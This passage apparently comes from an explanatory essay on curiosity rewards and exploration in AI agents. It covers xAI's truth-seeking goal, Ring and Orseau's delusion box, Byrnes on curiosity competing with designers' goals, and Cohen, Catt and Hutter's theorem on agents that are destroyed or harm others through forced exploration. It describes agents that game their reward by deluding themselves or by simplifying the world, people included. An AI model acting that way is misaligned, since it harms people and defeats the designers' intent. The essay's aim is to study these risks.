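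xAI's own summary of the event, as reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, adds a further complication. It describes the aim as minimizing the error between what one believes and what is true. That is the opposite of rewarding error. An agent can reduce its errors by learning about the world, but also by making the world simpler, and people are among the harder things to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent takes the easy way when it programs the delusion box. Orseau warns of something similar in the interview. An agent that merely wanted to be able to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where every observation is the same. Musk presumably had a sincere search for truth in mind, but a designer would have to find a formula that rewards the search and not the shortcut.

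Critics also reject the comparison with asteroids. A superintelligence could use the Earth's resources for other things, and it might find a society of AIs or a vast experiment more interesting than humanity. The proposal also requires judgement calls, because the encoder determines which differences count towards a curiosity reward, and someone has to choose the encoder or the signal that trains it. If the encoder dropped most of what distinguishes one human life from another, the agent would get little curiosity reward from observing people.

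In his post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares disputes a different assumption, that an intelligent mind has to value curiosity. The BAMDP framework shows how a mind could get those benefits without valuing curiosity. In one of Lidayan and colleagues' examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed and can either eat there or use energy to inspect a nearby bush, which has better food in one case out of ten. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to the future, its best policy is to inspect the bush, even without a reward for curiosity. If it cares mostly about the next meal, it stays on the weed. The caterpillar explores only to get food, and it stops when the food it expects to find no longer justifies the energy.

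Real agents, unlike this caterpillar, can't calculate the value of information exactly. Lidayan and colleagues note that common reinforcement-learning algorithms don't account for it by themselves, which is why novelty bonuses are so popular. In the sparse VizDoom task, agents without such a bonus never found the vest. This shows that curiosity rewards are useful in training, but not that a finished system should keep one as a goal.

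Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects a curiosity drive to make an AI more capable but also harder to align. When a system maximizes a weighted sum of extrinsic and curiosity rewards, its designers' goals compete with whatever earns a curiosity reward, and a more capable system will be better at finding such things. A potential-based reward would in principle remove the conflict, because the bonus would not change which policy is optimal. This works only if the extrinsic reward already describes what the designers want, and specifying such a reward is the harder problem.

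### Trying everything

Exploration can be dangerous even for an agent that cares only about its task. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents whose expected reward, in any computable world, eventually converges to the best they could still achieve from their current position. They assume that the true world contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever.

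The first step of the proof is to show that an agent with the guarantee must try everything again and again. Suppose the agent stopped pulling a certain lever for good after a thousand disappointing pulls. Some computable world looks the same up to that point, but there the next pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent would fail in that world, so it wouldn't have the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to every computable plan and to every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

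If some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape only if destroying itself becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer do anything dangerous to itself has lost many of its abilities. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Never testing the idea kept him safe, but it meant giving up the guarantee.

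The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's observations, including disasters for other people. If the agent keeps having opportunities to cause such an event, eventually the event happens or the opportunities end.

The paper's agents seek reward and explore only as much as their guarantee requires, so the paper doesn't prove, despite its title, that curiosity as a goal is fatal. A policy whose curiosity reward fades has no such guarantee, and neither does AIXI, which may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a Bayesian agent has a safe action worth 0.5 and another action that may some day start to give more reward. After the second action fails at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again and survives, though it may miss something valuable.

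The result applies to agents that explore through information gain. BayesExp and Inq, two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, explore as a knowledge-seeking agent would, but in bursts, and they end up destroyed or incapacitated. This seems to conflict with Orseau and colleagues' finding that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The likely explanation is that a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to enter a trap it expects, because it would learn little there. An agent that must test every possibility has to enter even the traps it expects, and neither kind of agent can avoid a trap it has no reason to expect.

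The theorem assumes that the agent can't exclude any computable world, so it would be weaker if a designer could rule out some worlds in advance. Cohen and colleagues propose a different approach, an agent called Mentee that uses expected information gain to decide when to explore, but then lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the actions. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple test world with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing agents that have the stronger guarantee. Because the mentor chooses which risks to take during exploration, the mentor's judgement is the main safeguard, and it can fail if the mentor doesn't know about a danger.
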